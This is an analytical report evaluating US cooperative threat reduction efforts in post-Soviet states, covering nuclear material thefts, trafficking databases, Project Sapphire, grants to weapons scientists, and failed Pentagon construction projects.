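In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an employee of the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent over five months, an average of about 10 grams a day. Police found him with the uranium at Podolsk's railway station during an unrelated investigation, and a court gave him three years' probation. Better exit detectors and uranium measurements might have stopped him, since he had to carry the material out many times.

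The second case involved the navy. In November 1993 thieves took about 4.5 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 20 percent, from the Sevmorput shipyard near Murmansk. They hid it in a garage for several months while they looked for a buyer, according to the Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. Then a suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer, and the co-worker told the authorities. Two of the three people arrested were naval officers.

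In August 1994, a regular Lufthansa flight from Moscow carried 363 grams of plutonium to Munich, where the buyers were undercover German police. The plutonium had probably come from a research institute in Obninsk. Many Germans were outraged that their intelligence service had allowed plutonium onto a passenger plane, and parliament investigated.

None of these thieves took enough for a bomb, and none is known to have found a real buyer. But in all three cases the material had left its site, and the discovery came from police work, an informant or luck. Thieves who already had a buyer would have had less need to ask around, so they would have been less likely to be caught.

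### What the trafficking databases can show

In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, set up a database of trafficking incidents. By the end of 2001 it listed 181 confirmed incidents. Seventeen of these involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and more than half of the 17 dated from 1993 to 1995. According to the Atomic Archive, "confirmed" means that the government concerned verified the incident through official channels. The database therefore depends on which cases governments choose to report.

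Researchers at Stanford University kept a list that also drew on other sources. Zaitseva and Steinhausler describe 25 incidents since 1992, including eight credible ones that nobody had officially reported to the IAEA. The totals by weight differ even more. Potter and Sokova calculate that the IAEA's cases from 1993 to 2001 total 8.73 kilograms, compared with more than 40 kilograms in the Stanford database.

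A few doubtful cases have a large effect on these totals. Potter and Sokova's list comes to over 42 kilograms, including 18.5 from one attempted theft in the Chelyabinsk region. In December 1998, two days before Russia's annual holiday for the secret services, the regional security service announced that it had foiled the plot. As far as anyone could find, no trial followed, and some Russian researchers suspect that the service invented the case to impress its headquarters. More than a third of the IAEA total is 3.05 kilograms that Russia reported seizing in St. Petersburg in 1994, and some Russian analysts doubt the official account of that case too.

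Other losses never appeared on the IAEA's list. About 2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium disappeared from an institute in Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, sometime between 1992 and 1997. Russian inspectors discovered the loss only because they could compare the empty building with an inventory from 1992. Many Russian sites lacked a reliable inventory. Bellona (2002) reported that in 2002 Russia's nuclear regulator acknowledged losses, most often at fuel plants in Elektrostal and Novosibirsk, but gave no dates.

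The databases are useful for learning what kinds of sites lose material, how thieves carry it and who catches them. They also give a rough minimum for the amount of material that got out, provided the doubtful cases are excluded. They cannot give a theft rate, because nobody knows what share of thefts ends in a seizure.

### Why did the recorded thefts stop?

The most striking evidence for the program is a sudden drop in thefts. The National Academy of Sciences counts 23 discovered thefts at Russian atomic ministry facilities across 1993 and 1994, and none in 1995 or 1996. Other official figures are harder to interpret. The Moscow Times' *Ministry Says Low-Grade Nuclear Thefts Up* reports Interior Ministry counts that fell, despite the headline. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International quotes a count by Nikolai Redin, the atomic ministry's deputy head of security, and Potter and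 Sokova collected two more from other ministry officials.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences | Discovered thefts at atomic ministry facilities | 23 in 1993–94, none in 1995–96 |
| Interior Ministry, 1995 | Thefts of radioactive material | 27 in 1993, 16 in 1994, 9 in the first nine months of 1995 |
| Redin | Thefts from Russian sites | up to 30 in 1992–95, none since |
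| Atomic ministry's accounting chief, 1999 | Thefts of nuclear material | 52 |
| Deputy atomic energy minister, 2000 | Attempted thefts in the previous ten years | at least 23 |

Most of these thefts did not involve bomb material. Redin said staff had taken natural and low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. He also said nobody had ever stolen weapons-grade material, but the Podolsk case contradicts this.

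Seizures of bomb material followed a similar pattern. Ewell found seven unambiguous cases from 1992 through 1994 and none in the next three years. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If such cases had kept occurring independently at the same average rate, the probability of three years without one would be e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. Three of the seven seizures may have had a common source in Obninsk, but even if they count as one case, the probability is e⁻⁵, about 1 in 150. Probably either fewer thefts occurred or fewer came to light.

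The American program was growing in 1995, and Luch and Obninsk, two places from which material had apparently leaked, received extensive security improvements. But the timing does not fit well with the program having caused the drop in thefts. By the Interior Ministry's count, thefts had already fallen by about 40 percent between 1993 and 1994, when the program had $11 million and agreements at only nine sites. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) describes the American effort as slow to start. According to the Research Council's 1997 report, the improvements were not yet complete at any Russian facility. By then, recorded thefts had been at zero for two years.

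The timing of Russia's own measures fits the drop better. The Interior Ministry sent 6,000 additional servicemen to guard nuclear sites in 1994 and 1995. Better security may therefore explain part of the drop even if American equipment contributed little. Quick fixes could also have helped before the full systems were ready, particularly against employees who had been walking out through unmonitored doors.

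**Worse detection or reporting.** Thefts can be discovered long after they happen. In June 1995 Russian agents arrested three people who were trying to sell 1.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium stolen from the Elektrostal fuel plant in May 1994. Elektrostal belonged to the atomic ministry, so a count by date of discovery should include at least one case in 1995. The count of zero either omits this case or goes by date of theft, which would make it too low for the latest years because some thefts from those years are still undiscovered. In 2000 police reportedly caught a man in Elektrostal with another 3.7 kilograms, which an atomic ministry official thought might have been stolen in the mid-1990s.

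The police may also have been searching less. After the Munich scandal, Western intelligence services had reason to avoid stings, and according to some of Ewell's sources, agents sometimes turned away nuclear material they were offered. With fewer agents posing as buyers, police would make fewer arrests even if thefts continued at the same rate. New detectors and inventories should have exposed more thefts from the sites that had them, but the loss of stings could have mattered more because police had made most of the earlier discoveries.

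Small amounts of bomb material began turning up again in 1999, including 10 grams at the Bulgarian border and, in April 2000, 920 grams in Batumi, Georgia. These seizures prove that some material was outside official control. They are weaker evidence that thefts had continued, because smugglers could have been holding the material since the early 1990s.

Redin blamed the early thefts on press stories about a black market with "incredibly high prices" and said that no such market existed. He had an interest in playing down the danger, but most of the known cases support him on this point. The sellers were amateurs, and in most cases the buyers were undercover police or intelligence agents. All seven of Ewell's cases ended in convictions. Employees who followed the news could have learned that stolen uranium was hard to sell and likely to get them arrested, and their interest in stealing it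 would then have fallen even if security had not improved. This would not apply to professional smugglers who already had a buyer, and they would also be the hardest to catch.

The first drop in recorded thefts probably had more to do with additional Russian guards and amateur thieves becoming discouraged than with American equipment. It probably also looked sharper than it was because some thefts were discovered late. American equipment may have prevented more thefts later, once it was installed at many more sites. The argument for this is based mainly on how the equipment works, because few thefts were being recorded by then.

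### No baseline

In the introduction to its 1997 report, a Research Council committee that had visited sites and interviewed officials in the former Soviet Union said it had found "no good quantitative measures" of the American programs' effectiveness, for three reasons. Nobody knew how good the controls had been at the start. The committee could not separate the American contribution from the progress that the countries would have made alone. There were also no reliable data on sensitive goods leaving the region, legally or illegally.

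The National Research Council acknowledged that the committee relied on qualitative judgments and on the same indirect indicators the agencies used, mainly how widely security systems were in place and how well they worked. The committee's approval of the program is therefore informed expert opinion, but not an independent test of whether the agencies chose the right indicators.

In 1999 a second report from the National Academies concluded that without the American-financed program, the situation "undoubtedly would be far more dangerous". This sounds more confident than the 1997 finding, but the two are compatible. An expert who sees that a site with a broken gate now has a working alarm can reasonably conclude that theft has become harder, without knowing how many thefts the alarm prevented. The word "far" is more difficult to justify because it describes the size of the effect.

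Better data might have narrowed the uncertainty. The 1997 report recommended counting discovered and failed thefts, and later reports recommended collecting the security violations that Russian inspectors recorded. The Energy Department did not follow up, according to the National Academy of Sciences. Because sites joined the program in different years, evaluators with such records could have compared violations at improved sites with those at sites not yet improved. This comparison would have been more informative than tonnage, though imperfect, because the sites that joined first may have been unusual and new equipment reveals violations that guards used to miss.

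### Project Sapphire

The United States could also remove material. In 1994 the Ulba metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, held about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium left over from a Soviet submarine fuel project. The plant had poor security and records. In a secret operation called Project Sapphire, a team of 31 Americans spent four weeks that autumn repacking the contents of 1,032 containers into 448 shipping containers. Military cargo planes then flew them to the United States. The head of Kazakhstan's nuclear energy agency said his country received about $30 million in compensation.

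This was enough uranium for 24 bombs, by GAO's figure of 25 kilograms per bomb. The compensation was about $1.25 million for each bomb's worth, not counting the cost of the operation. There is no comparable figure for guarding, because guards and equipment cost money for as long as the material stays where it is. The Energy Department announced in 1996 that it had finished its improvements at the only known site with such material in Belarus, but the Research Council thought American specialists should keep visiting to make sure the systems kept working.

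The benefit of removing material is also easier to estimate than the benefit of guarding it better, because there is no remaining risk at the site to estimate. Suppose the chance of a serious theft from a site is 5 percent over ten years. Removing all the material, as Project Sapphire did, reduces that chance to zero, for a benefit of 5 percentage points less any small risk at the new location. Better guarding might reduce it to 4 percent or to 1 percent, so an evaluator also has to estimate the remaining risk to know whether the benefit is closer to 1 point or 4.

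That estimate is still difficult and depends partly on whether anybody was trying to get the uranium. American officials spoke at the time of Iranian interest in the plant. But Ulba also made reactor fuel and worked with beryllium, which has civilian and military uses, so interest in the plant does not prove that Iran tried to buy the bomb material. The Americans kept the operation secret so that no other government would learn of the uranium and try to steal it, which made sense whether or not a buyer existed. Russian officials called the material "waste" and did not want it back.

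There is better evidence that employees could have stolen the submarine fuel. In December 1996 a court in Kazakhstan sentenced 18 people for thefts that included 146 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Ewell writes that a former Ulba employee had recruited mid-level staff at the plant and at a nearby metal works, and that partners in Russia looked for customers. The low-enriched uranium could not be used in a bomb without further enrichment, and the plant may have guarded it less closely than the submarine fuel. Still, the case shows that insiders could get large amounts of uranium out of Ulba. Project Sapphire was probably worth doing for that reason alone, even if nobody had yet made an offer for the submarine fuel.

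Most of Russia's material could not be handled the same way, because Russia wanted to keep much of it for weapons, submarines and research. The Research Council instead recommended moving it into fewer buildings, which would at least reduce the number of places to guard. It also recommended removing all highly enriched uranium from research facilities outside Russia.

### How countries are scored today

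American specialists no longer have regular access to Russian nuclear sites, so outsiders now rely more on public information. The best-known attempt to turn this information into a measure is the NTI Nuclear Security Index, which compares countries' security conditions without site inspections. Past editions scored countries from 0 to 100, using indicators such as how much material they hold, their security regulations, their treaty commitments, and political stability and corruption.

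The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026) finds a "dramatic deterioration" in the United States and Russia, which have 79 percent of all weapons-usable nuclear material. Russia's score fell mainly because it suspended international cooperation and produced more such material. The American score fell the most of any country's between editions, chiefly because the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, had lost some of its independence.

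These changes are indirect evidence about physical security, such as fences and guards. A regulator under political pressure may overlook violations, so its loss of independence is a reasonable warning sign, but the locks at American sites could be as good as before. A country could also improve its score by passing a strict law that its plants ignore.

The index is more useful for finding gaps in the rules. According to the 2026 edition, measures against insiders, such as vetting staff, remain weak or absent in most countries with nuclear materials or facilities. This gap is serious because employees committed many of the known thefts. Because the index appears regularly, it also gives reviewers a record of earlier conditions to compare with later ones, which the Research Council lacked in 1997. It is much harder to check whether low-scoring countries lose more material, because governments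 still decide which thefts to report.

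## Did grants keep weapons scientists from working for hostile states?

The guards and vaults that protected uranium could not stop scientists from selling their knowledge. GAO reported in 2001 that between 30,000 and 75,000 scientists had worked on the Soviet Union's weapons of mass destruction. After the breakup, many lost their jobs or much of their pay. By 1996 the staff of Chelyabinsk-70 had gone more than five months without wages and were "close to starvation", according to a memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

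Western governments worried that Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group would hire weapons scientists, who could sell advice without emigrating. Selling advice doesn't leave a gap in an inventory or set off a detector at a border, so outsiders were even less likely to learn of it than of a uranium theft.

### Paying for civilian research

The main response was to offer weapons scientists paid civilian work in their own countries. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow dates from 1992. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* says its members came to include the European Union and twelve countries, seven of them former Soviet republics. GAO's *Biological Weapons* explains that CTR provided some of ISTC's early American funding until the State Department took over in 1996. Between 1994 and 2001, Congress appropriated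 $227 million for ISTC and a sister center in Ukraine, according to GAO.

In 1994, the Energy Department started its own program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP). It added to scientists' salaries and worked with American companies to try to create permanent private-sector jobs for them. ISTC handled some of the payments, through a process GAO described in a December 2007 audit of IPP. Each quarter, after receiving invoices and technical reports, ISTC sent money directly to participants' bank accounts. Participants had to declare any weapons experience and choose a code for it, such as uranium separation or missile guidance. The institute's director and the ministry in charge both certified the declaration. ISTC could not check it independently because Russia refused to supply the scientists' résumés.

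### Who got the money

The Energy Department said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists by April 2007, but that total included people who had never worked on weapons. To find out how many, GAO examined the 97 projects for which it could get complete payment records.

| Participants in the 97 projects | People | Payments ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,453 | 25.1 |
| Claimed no weapons experience | 3,472 (54%) | 10.1 (40%) |
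| Born in 1970 or later | 972 (15%) | 3.6 (14%) |

The Energy Department's guidance required at least 60 percent of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. The staff could also change after approval. One project to find new bioactive compounds in Russia listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152. An American laboratory official was confident that another project, worth $250,000, was supporting former biological weapons scientists. When GAO's auditors visited in July 2007, the Russian project leader told them that the institute had never done biological weapons research, and the department canceled the project.

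GAO did not choose its projects at random, so the 54 percent may not hold for the whole program. The true share without weapons experience may also be lower, because Russian scientists had reasons to hide weapons work from a foreign funder. In 2005, Pentagon auditors had found that 90 percent of the participants in one project lacked weapons experience. Officials at the American laboratory in charge said the auditors were "just plain wrong" and that participants had been told not to discuss such work. GAO replied that the payment records showed nobody had prevented participants from declaring it. The evidence from participants' ages is harder to dispute, because those born in 1970 or later were 21 at most when the Soviet Union dissolved.

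The Energy Department responded by criticizing GAO's choice of projects and said that American agencies gave limited weight to scientists' answers to direct questions about their weapons work. It accepted eight of the eleven recommendations, including one for better checks on participants' backgrounds. It rejected the main recommendation, to reassess whether the program was still needed, saying it had already done so. GAO answered that the department's 2004 and 2006 reviews had covered all its scientist programs together, including one that had since ended.

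Officials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American weapons laboratories, defended the payments to younger people by saying that older colleagues can pass on their expertise. This is plausible, but the same argument would justify paying almost anyone at a weapons institute. It is also harder to accept because officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists. The program may therefore have helped some weapons institutes keep operating.

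The department also claimed to have helped create 2,790 long-term private jobs, but 898 of these were part-time, so the people who held them could still be working at a weapons institute. One institute that had reported 350 jobs could confirm no more than 160. An American company had estimated its job count by dividing its spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by an average engineer's salary.

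Even a grant to the right person might have gone to someone who would never have worked for Iran. Bellona (2008) noted that little know-how traceable to Russia had reached hostile countries, and concluded that IPP had apparently prevented a brain drain. That inference has the same weakness as crediting CTR with the absence of stolen warheads. GAO told Congress in 2001 that the effect of aid on scientists' motivations was inherently difficult to assess.

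### Asking the scientists

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, tried to measure those motivations. In their PONARS Eurasia policy memo, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they wrote that they had seen "no evidence that these programs are effective". In 2002 and 2003 they surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, and published the results in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005).

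Ball described the survey in a December 2004 lecture, summarized in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* The respondents worked at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. They answered questions about their willingness to move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea for work.

About 21 percent of the scientists surveyed were likely to consider going to work for a hostile state. Women, older scientists and people in the Moscow area were less willing, while past weapons research made no difference. Among scientists with Western grants, 12 percent were willing to go, compared with 25 percent of those without, and Ball concluded that "the programs work".

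Comparing Russian scientists who had Western grants with those who did not comes closer to a counterfactual than anything in the Scorecard, because the thousands of scientists in both groups went through the same crisis. The answers of those without grants are a rough guide to what the grantees would have said without the money. If the grants caused the whole gap between the two groups, every 100 grants left 13 fewer scientists willing to go to work for a hostile state. If only 46 of the 100 grantees had worked on weapons, as in GAO's sample of Energy Department projects, about six of those 13 would be weapons scientists.

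The gap between 12 and 25 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the sampling error would be around 6 percentage points either way, though probably somewhat more because colleagues at the same institute tend to resemble each other. However, two equal groups with those rates would average 18.5 percent, not the overall 21 percent. The 12 and 25 may be estimates adjusted for differences such as age.

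### How far to trust the answers

Funders did not award the grants at random. Physicists who win Western grants probably have better English, more colleagues abroad and better prospects than those who don't, and may never have been tempted to work for Iran. Ball and Gerber partly addressed this by looking at scientists who had received only Russian grants. These scientists had also succeeded in getting research money, but they were more willing to work for hostile states than those with Western grants. Talent alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though contacts in the West still could.

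Unsuccessful applicants for Western grants would make a better comparison group, because they had also sought Western money. But the survey included only about 72 of them, and Ball's figure of 25 percent combines them with people who had never applied. The survey could instead understate the effect of the grants if the science centers chose the people they thought most likely to leave, because those grantees would have started out more willing to go than their colleagues.

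Scientists who would consider moving may also never do so. If a fifth of even 30,000 weapons scientists had been willing to go, there would have been 6,000 potential recruits. Yet Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reports that few had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities. Perhaps most of those willing to go never got an offer. So halving the number who would consider going might not halve the number who go, especially if a hostile government can easily offer more than a modest grant.

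A scientist who answered yes was not necessarily willing to work on weapons. A chemist, for example, might have been thinking of a teaching job in Damascus. Conversely, a scientist who would sell advice from home but did not want to move could truthfully have answered no.

The question was also sensitive, so some scientists may not have answered it candidly. If everybody was equally reluctant to admit an interest in Iran, the true figure would be higher than 21 percent, but grantees would still be less willing than the rest. But the comparison would be misleading if grantees were more reluctant than others to admit it. They had more to lose, and the State Department's science center program had funded the survey, which was meant to evaluate that same program. Suppose that 25 percent of each group were willing to go, but half of the willing grantees hid it. The survey would then show 12 or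 13 percent for grantees and 25 percent for everyone else, almost exactly the published result, even though the grants had changed nobody's mind.

The biggest gap in the sample is nuclear weapons designers. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy did not let the researchers into its institutes, so they could not question the designers at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. The results are better evidence about biologists, chemists and physicists elsewhere than about bomb designers, who might have been more loyal to the state, or more tempted by foreign offers because their skills were worth more.

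Surveying the same scientists before and after they received a grant would have removed much of the doubt about whether recipients already differed from other scientists. The State Department became interested in tracking scientists' attitudes. The White House budget office's *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment* rated the department's program "Moderately Effective" in 2004, and a 2005 follow-up plan called for a review of ways to monitor the program's effect on those attitudes.

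### A natural experiment with $500 grants

A private program offers a cleaner comparison. In December 1992 the financier George Soros pledged $100 million to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation first gave emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary at the time, to more than 26,000 people. To move quickly, it used a simple rule. Basic researchers qualified if they had published at least three articles in approved journals since 1988, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and promised to spend most of 1993 on their research.

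In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) used the publication rule in a regression discontinuity design to estimate the grants' effects. For example, two physicists in Moscow might each have published two articles in 1992 and one earlier article, the first physicist's in 1988 and the second's in 1987. Only the first could get the grant, although the two were otherwise very similar. Neither could have arranged to qualify, because the earlier articles came out years before the program existed. If the careers of many such pairs diverged after 1993, the grant is the likely reason.

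Ganguli compared published scientists on either side of the threshold, whether or not they had applied. Many of those who qualified never got a grant. Her records show grants for 26 percent of the scientists just above the threshold and 11 percent of those just below, the latter partly because of errors in matching names. Crossing the threshold therefore raised the chance of a grant by only about 15 percentage points, and the difference between the two groups has to be scaled up to give the effect of a grant. From 1994 to 1997 the scientists above the threshold published about 0.4 more articles each:

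0.4 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.7 additional articles per grant

Her main estimate, which adjusts for the length of scientists' careers, was lower, at 1.9. The table gives her main results. She counted scientists as staying in science if they published anything during the period, and as emigrating if they published with a foreign address.

| | Just below the threshold | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
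| Articles, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Articles, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 (borderline significance) |
| Stayed in science, 1994–97 | 60% | +8 points (not significant) |
| Stayed in science, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points |
| Emigrated after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points (not significant) |

As a check, Ganguli repeated the comparison at a made-up threshold of four articles, where everyone on both sides qualified for the grant. She found no jump in publications there, which supports her interpretation of the result at the real threshold.

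The results for emigration are less consistent. The grant appeared to reduce emigration by 32 percentage points in Moscow but had no clear effect elsewhere. The Moscow estimate is hard to take literally, because only 10 percent of the scientists just below the threshold had emigrated. The foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of the top scientists, and this second grant raised emigration among team leaders by 5.7 percentage points. Ganguli suggests that it kept them productive enough to get jobs abroad later. The abstract of the published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), reports the effects on publications and on staying in science but does not mention emigration.

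Ganguli's study is only indirect evidence about weapons proliferation, because it covers basic researchers and has no information on weapons work. Many of the scientists who emigrated went to the United States, Israel or Europe, which was a loss for Russian science but not the danger Congress was paying to prevent. A physicist who joined a secret weapons program in Iran would probably have stopped publishing, and would then appear in Ganguli's data as having left science.

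Ganguli's study also measured whether grants kept people in science, which is different from keeping them away from hostile states. Half of the scientists just below the grant threshold published nothing from 1998 to 2002, and many of them had probably found other work at home. A former bomb designer with a sales job in Russia was not helping Iran, and a grant that kept the same person in a laboratory would also have preserved their weapons skills. The study does show that a few hundred dollars could change a scientist's career in 1993, which makes it more believable that the grants caused some of the difference Ball and Gerber found.

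The money probably mattered less as Russia recovered. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 institutes in GAO's audit said that salaries arrived regularly and scientists were unlikely to leave for hostile countries, though many said the program had been particularly helpful in the late 1990s. The State Department had already begun to "graduate" institutes that no longer needed its support, but the Energy Department was still paying for 35 projects at 17 of those institutes.

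## Which projects failed, and did the gains last?

By 2003 the CTR program had spent nearly $200 million on two Russian plants that never disposed of any rocket fuel. That was about 4 percent of the $5.1 billion Congress had appropriated for the program. The Pentagon finished a third troubled project, a storage facility at Mayak for plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads, but Russia planned to fill only a quarter of it.

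| Project | American spending | What the plan relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuel plant, Krasnoyarsk | $95.5 million | Russia would hand over its surplus missile fuel | Russia used most of the fuel for its space program |
| Solid-rocket plant, Votkinsk | $99.7 million | The region would provide land | The region refused |
| Fissile material store, Mayak | $335 million, plus $69 million for containers | Russia would pay half and fill the building | Russia did not pay its share and offered to fill a quarter |

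### The missile fuel

In the early 1990s Russia asked for help disposing of 30,000 metric tons of heptyl, the fuel in its liquid-fueled missiles, and of the oxidizer that burns with it. Russia's storage tanks were filling up, and crews needed somewhere to put the fuel before they could scrap more missiles. The Pentagon built a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, to turn heptyl into commercial products. Meanwhile, Russia had been using its heptyl to launch Proton rockets, and in January 2002, with the plant almost ready for testing, Russian space officials let slip that hardly any was left.

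The plan had looked reasonable in 1992, when Russia's launches of heptyl-fueled rockets had fallen to 20, from 34 two years earlier. But that December, Russian officials told the Pentagon they expected to use about 3,000 tons of the missile fuel for launches. In 1993 the United States signed an agreement that let Russia sell commercial launches abroad. Russia then stopped making heptyl, and from 1995 to mid-2002 it launched 102 rockets that burned 12,500 tons. Engine tests may have used much more. These figures come from the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002), an audit that the Pentagon's leaders ordered within weeks of hearing the news.

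The program's reports had accurately shown a plant nearing completion, but nobody on the American side was measuring how much heptyl fuel was left. From 2000 the program's project plans listed risks such as a shortage of qualified operators and damage to equipment stored outdoors, but not the risk that Russia would use the fuel for something else. Inspectors checked the serial numbers on American-supplied fuel containers against a list but took the Russians' word for the contents, because they had neither the equipment nor the training to check them safely. They had no right to see the storage tanks or the railway records, and they made no inspections after June 1999.

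The agreement did not oblige Russia to deliver any fuel. The Defense Ministry owned the fuel and sold it. The Russian space agency's project manager gave the ministry 75 percent of the blame for not telling the Americans sooner, and his own agency 25 percent. He added that the Pentagon should have had an agreement with the ministry.

The project wasted money, but it did not prevent the missiles from being eliminated. The fuel was gone, and the Pentagon had spent at least another $41.7 million on railcars, containers and transport that helped remove it from the missiles. The Scorecard therefore had no row that could show the failure. For months, the United States paid more than $197,000 a month to guard and maintain the idle plant. In February 2003, the deputy secretary of defense approved dismantling it for salvage.

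### The plant at Votkinsk

Solid rocket fuel is harder to get rid of because it is cast inside the motor and crews cannot drain it. In April 1997 the Pentagon hired Lockheed Martin for $52.4 million to design and build a plant that would burn 17,494 tons of it in a closed chamber by the end of 2002. The first site was Perm, in the Urals. After residents objected on environmental grounds, the two governments moved the project in February 1998 to Votkinsk, where residents began protesting too.

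American managers expected the region to eventually accept the plant, since the region was poor and the plant would bring jobs. In July 2002 Russian officials promised to provide the land by September, but in January 2003 they wrote that they could not.

In 1997, the panel that evaluated Lockheed Martin's bid warned the Pentagon that Russian environmental permits could take much longer and cost much more than the company projected, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003). Yet GAO found that project managers did not list the land as a risk until April 2002. The project was doing well if measured by finished designs, since a contractor completed the plant's design in December 2002, a month before Russia canceled the project.

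Russia still had the rocket motors. The Pentagon expected to spend up to $44.9 million to store missiles temporarily and improve Russia's existing facilities for burning the fuel. This time it agreed to reimburse Russia only after the fuel was burned, so that Russia would bear the cost of another delay.

### The store at Mayak

The storage facility at Mayak cost much more. The Pentagon agreed in 1992 to help Russia store material from dismantled warheads, and later capped its contribution at $275 million, half the estimated cost. Russia did not pay the other half. The United States financed a smaller building, with room for 25,344 containers instead of 50,000, and finished it in December 2003.

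By then Russia no longer needed that much space. Two-thirds of the containers were meant to hold highly enriched uranium, but Russia was selling its surplus to the United States as reactor fuel. In April 2003 Russia's atomic energy ministry said it would store only 25 tons of plutonium, enough for 6,250 containers. That raised the construction cost per container in use from about $13,000 to about $54,000.

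The unused space at Mayak was partly good news, because uranium that has been turned into reactor fuel is safer than uranium in even the best vault. A more serious problem was that the Americans could not check what Russia put in the rest of the store. They wanted proof that the material came from warheads, that it was secure and that Russia would not put it back into weapons. Seventeen rounds of talks since 1997 had not produced a signed agreement on inspections, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003). Congress had tried to force an agreement by blocking new money for the store until the two countries reached one "incorporating the principle of transparency". The secretary of defense reported in 1999 that they had agreed on the principle, and construction continued.

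The Americans lost their leverage by building before Russia had committed to an amount of material. When they asked for that commitment in January 2003, Russian officials replied that no amendment was needed because the building was already 90 percent complete, the same figure that showed the Pentagon's progress.

The store began accepting weapons-grade material on July 11, 2006, according to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). The site's report left unclear whether the two sides had settled the question of access. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) puts the amount there at 25 tons, which is what Russia had offered in 2003. At GAO's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for about 3,000 bombs, so the store serves a real purpose even though most of its space is unused.

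### What the Pentagon changed

The Pentagon was partly to blame. From 1998 to 2003 it left key posts vacant in the office that was supposed to supervise CTR's costs and schedules, and the policy staff who filled in had little experience managing construction.

In 2003 the Pentagon filled the posts and changed how it ran projects. It divided each project into phases and set conditions that managers had to meet before they could spend money on the next phase. It also wrote down what each government had to provide, and officials from both sides began meeting twice a year to review those commitments. Under the new rules, the Pentagon dropped a missile project in Ukraine that year during its first phase because Ukraine's preferred method of destruction was too risky. The following spring it halted new construction at a chemical weapons plant in Shchuch'ye, Russia, for three months, until the Russians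 stopped demanding unnecessary changes to a boiler house.

Not every risk identified in an audit materialized. The 2003 audit warned that the Shchuch'ye plant could lose its land because of local opposition, as at Votkinsk, but the plant opened.

By June 2005 the Pentagon had completed 77 CTR projects but, even after the reforms, had not formally evaluated any of them afterward. It had agreed to periodic assessments when GAO recommended them in 2001. Without them, it had no systematic record of why most of its projects had worked, although it knew a great deal about why two had failed.

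### Who paid for the upkeep?

A silo needs no maintenance after its destruction, but an alarm system does. Officials called this problem sustainability.

The Energy Department was already paying for upkeep that it had expected Russia to cover. In 2002 Congress set a deadline of January 1, 2013 for Russia to support the whole system alone. In April 2007 the two governments agreed on a plan for Russia to maintain the equipment. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration said the plan would protect 14 years of American investment (NNSA, 2007).

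Progress toward the deadline was hard to follow. The Energy Department had guidelines listing seven elements of a sustainable system, but when GAO reviewed the work in 2007, the department had no information system for tracking Russian sites' progress toward them. It instead tracked the number of buildings "secured", which reached 175 by the end of fiscal 2006. Of these, 51 had received only quick initial upgrades and still lacked the rest of their planned equipment. The United States and Russia had not agreed on how Americans could visit 44 warhead sites to check the upkeep.

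Rosatom, the state agency that ran most of Russia's nuclear industry, refused GAO's auditors access, so they visited four institutes outside its control. A later GAO audit concluded that Russia was unlikely to take over the work by the 2013 deadline.

A simple calculation shows why upkeep matters, using an invented failure rate. Suppose that 10 percent of the working sensors at a site break each year and nobody repairs them:

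0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

After ten years, about a third of the sensors still work. A count of secured buildings would not have changed in that time, because a building is counted when its equipment is installed.

### How cooperation with Russia ended

The break with Russia came in two stages, and the first had little to do with Ukraine. In mid-2012 the United States proposed extending the umbrella agreement on roughly its original terms, set when Russia could not afford to secure its own weapons. Russia could now pay, and its officials did not want American contractors at sensitive military sites. According to Nikitin and Woolf, Russia signaled that October that it would let the agreement lapse, and it did so in June 2013. A narrower agreement, signed three days before the old one expired, covered Rosatom's civilian and material sites but not the Defense Ministry, so joint work on missiles and warheads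 ended.

The second stage followed Russia's annexation of Crimea. In 2014 the Energy Department canceled planned visits between American and Russian nuclear scientists. That December Congress withheld the $92.3 million the department had requested for securing nuclear material in Russia, according to Arms Control Today. The Stanley Foundation reported that Russia told the United States most joint projects would end after December 31.

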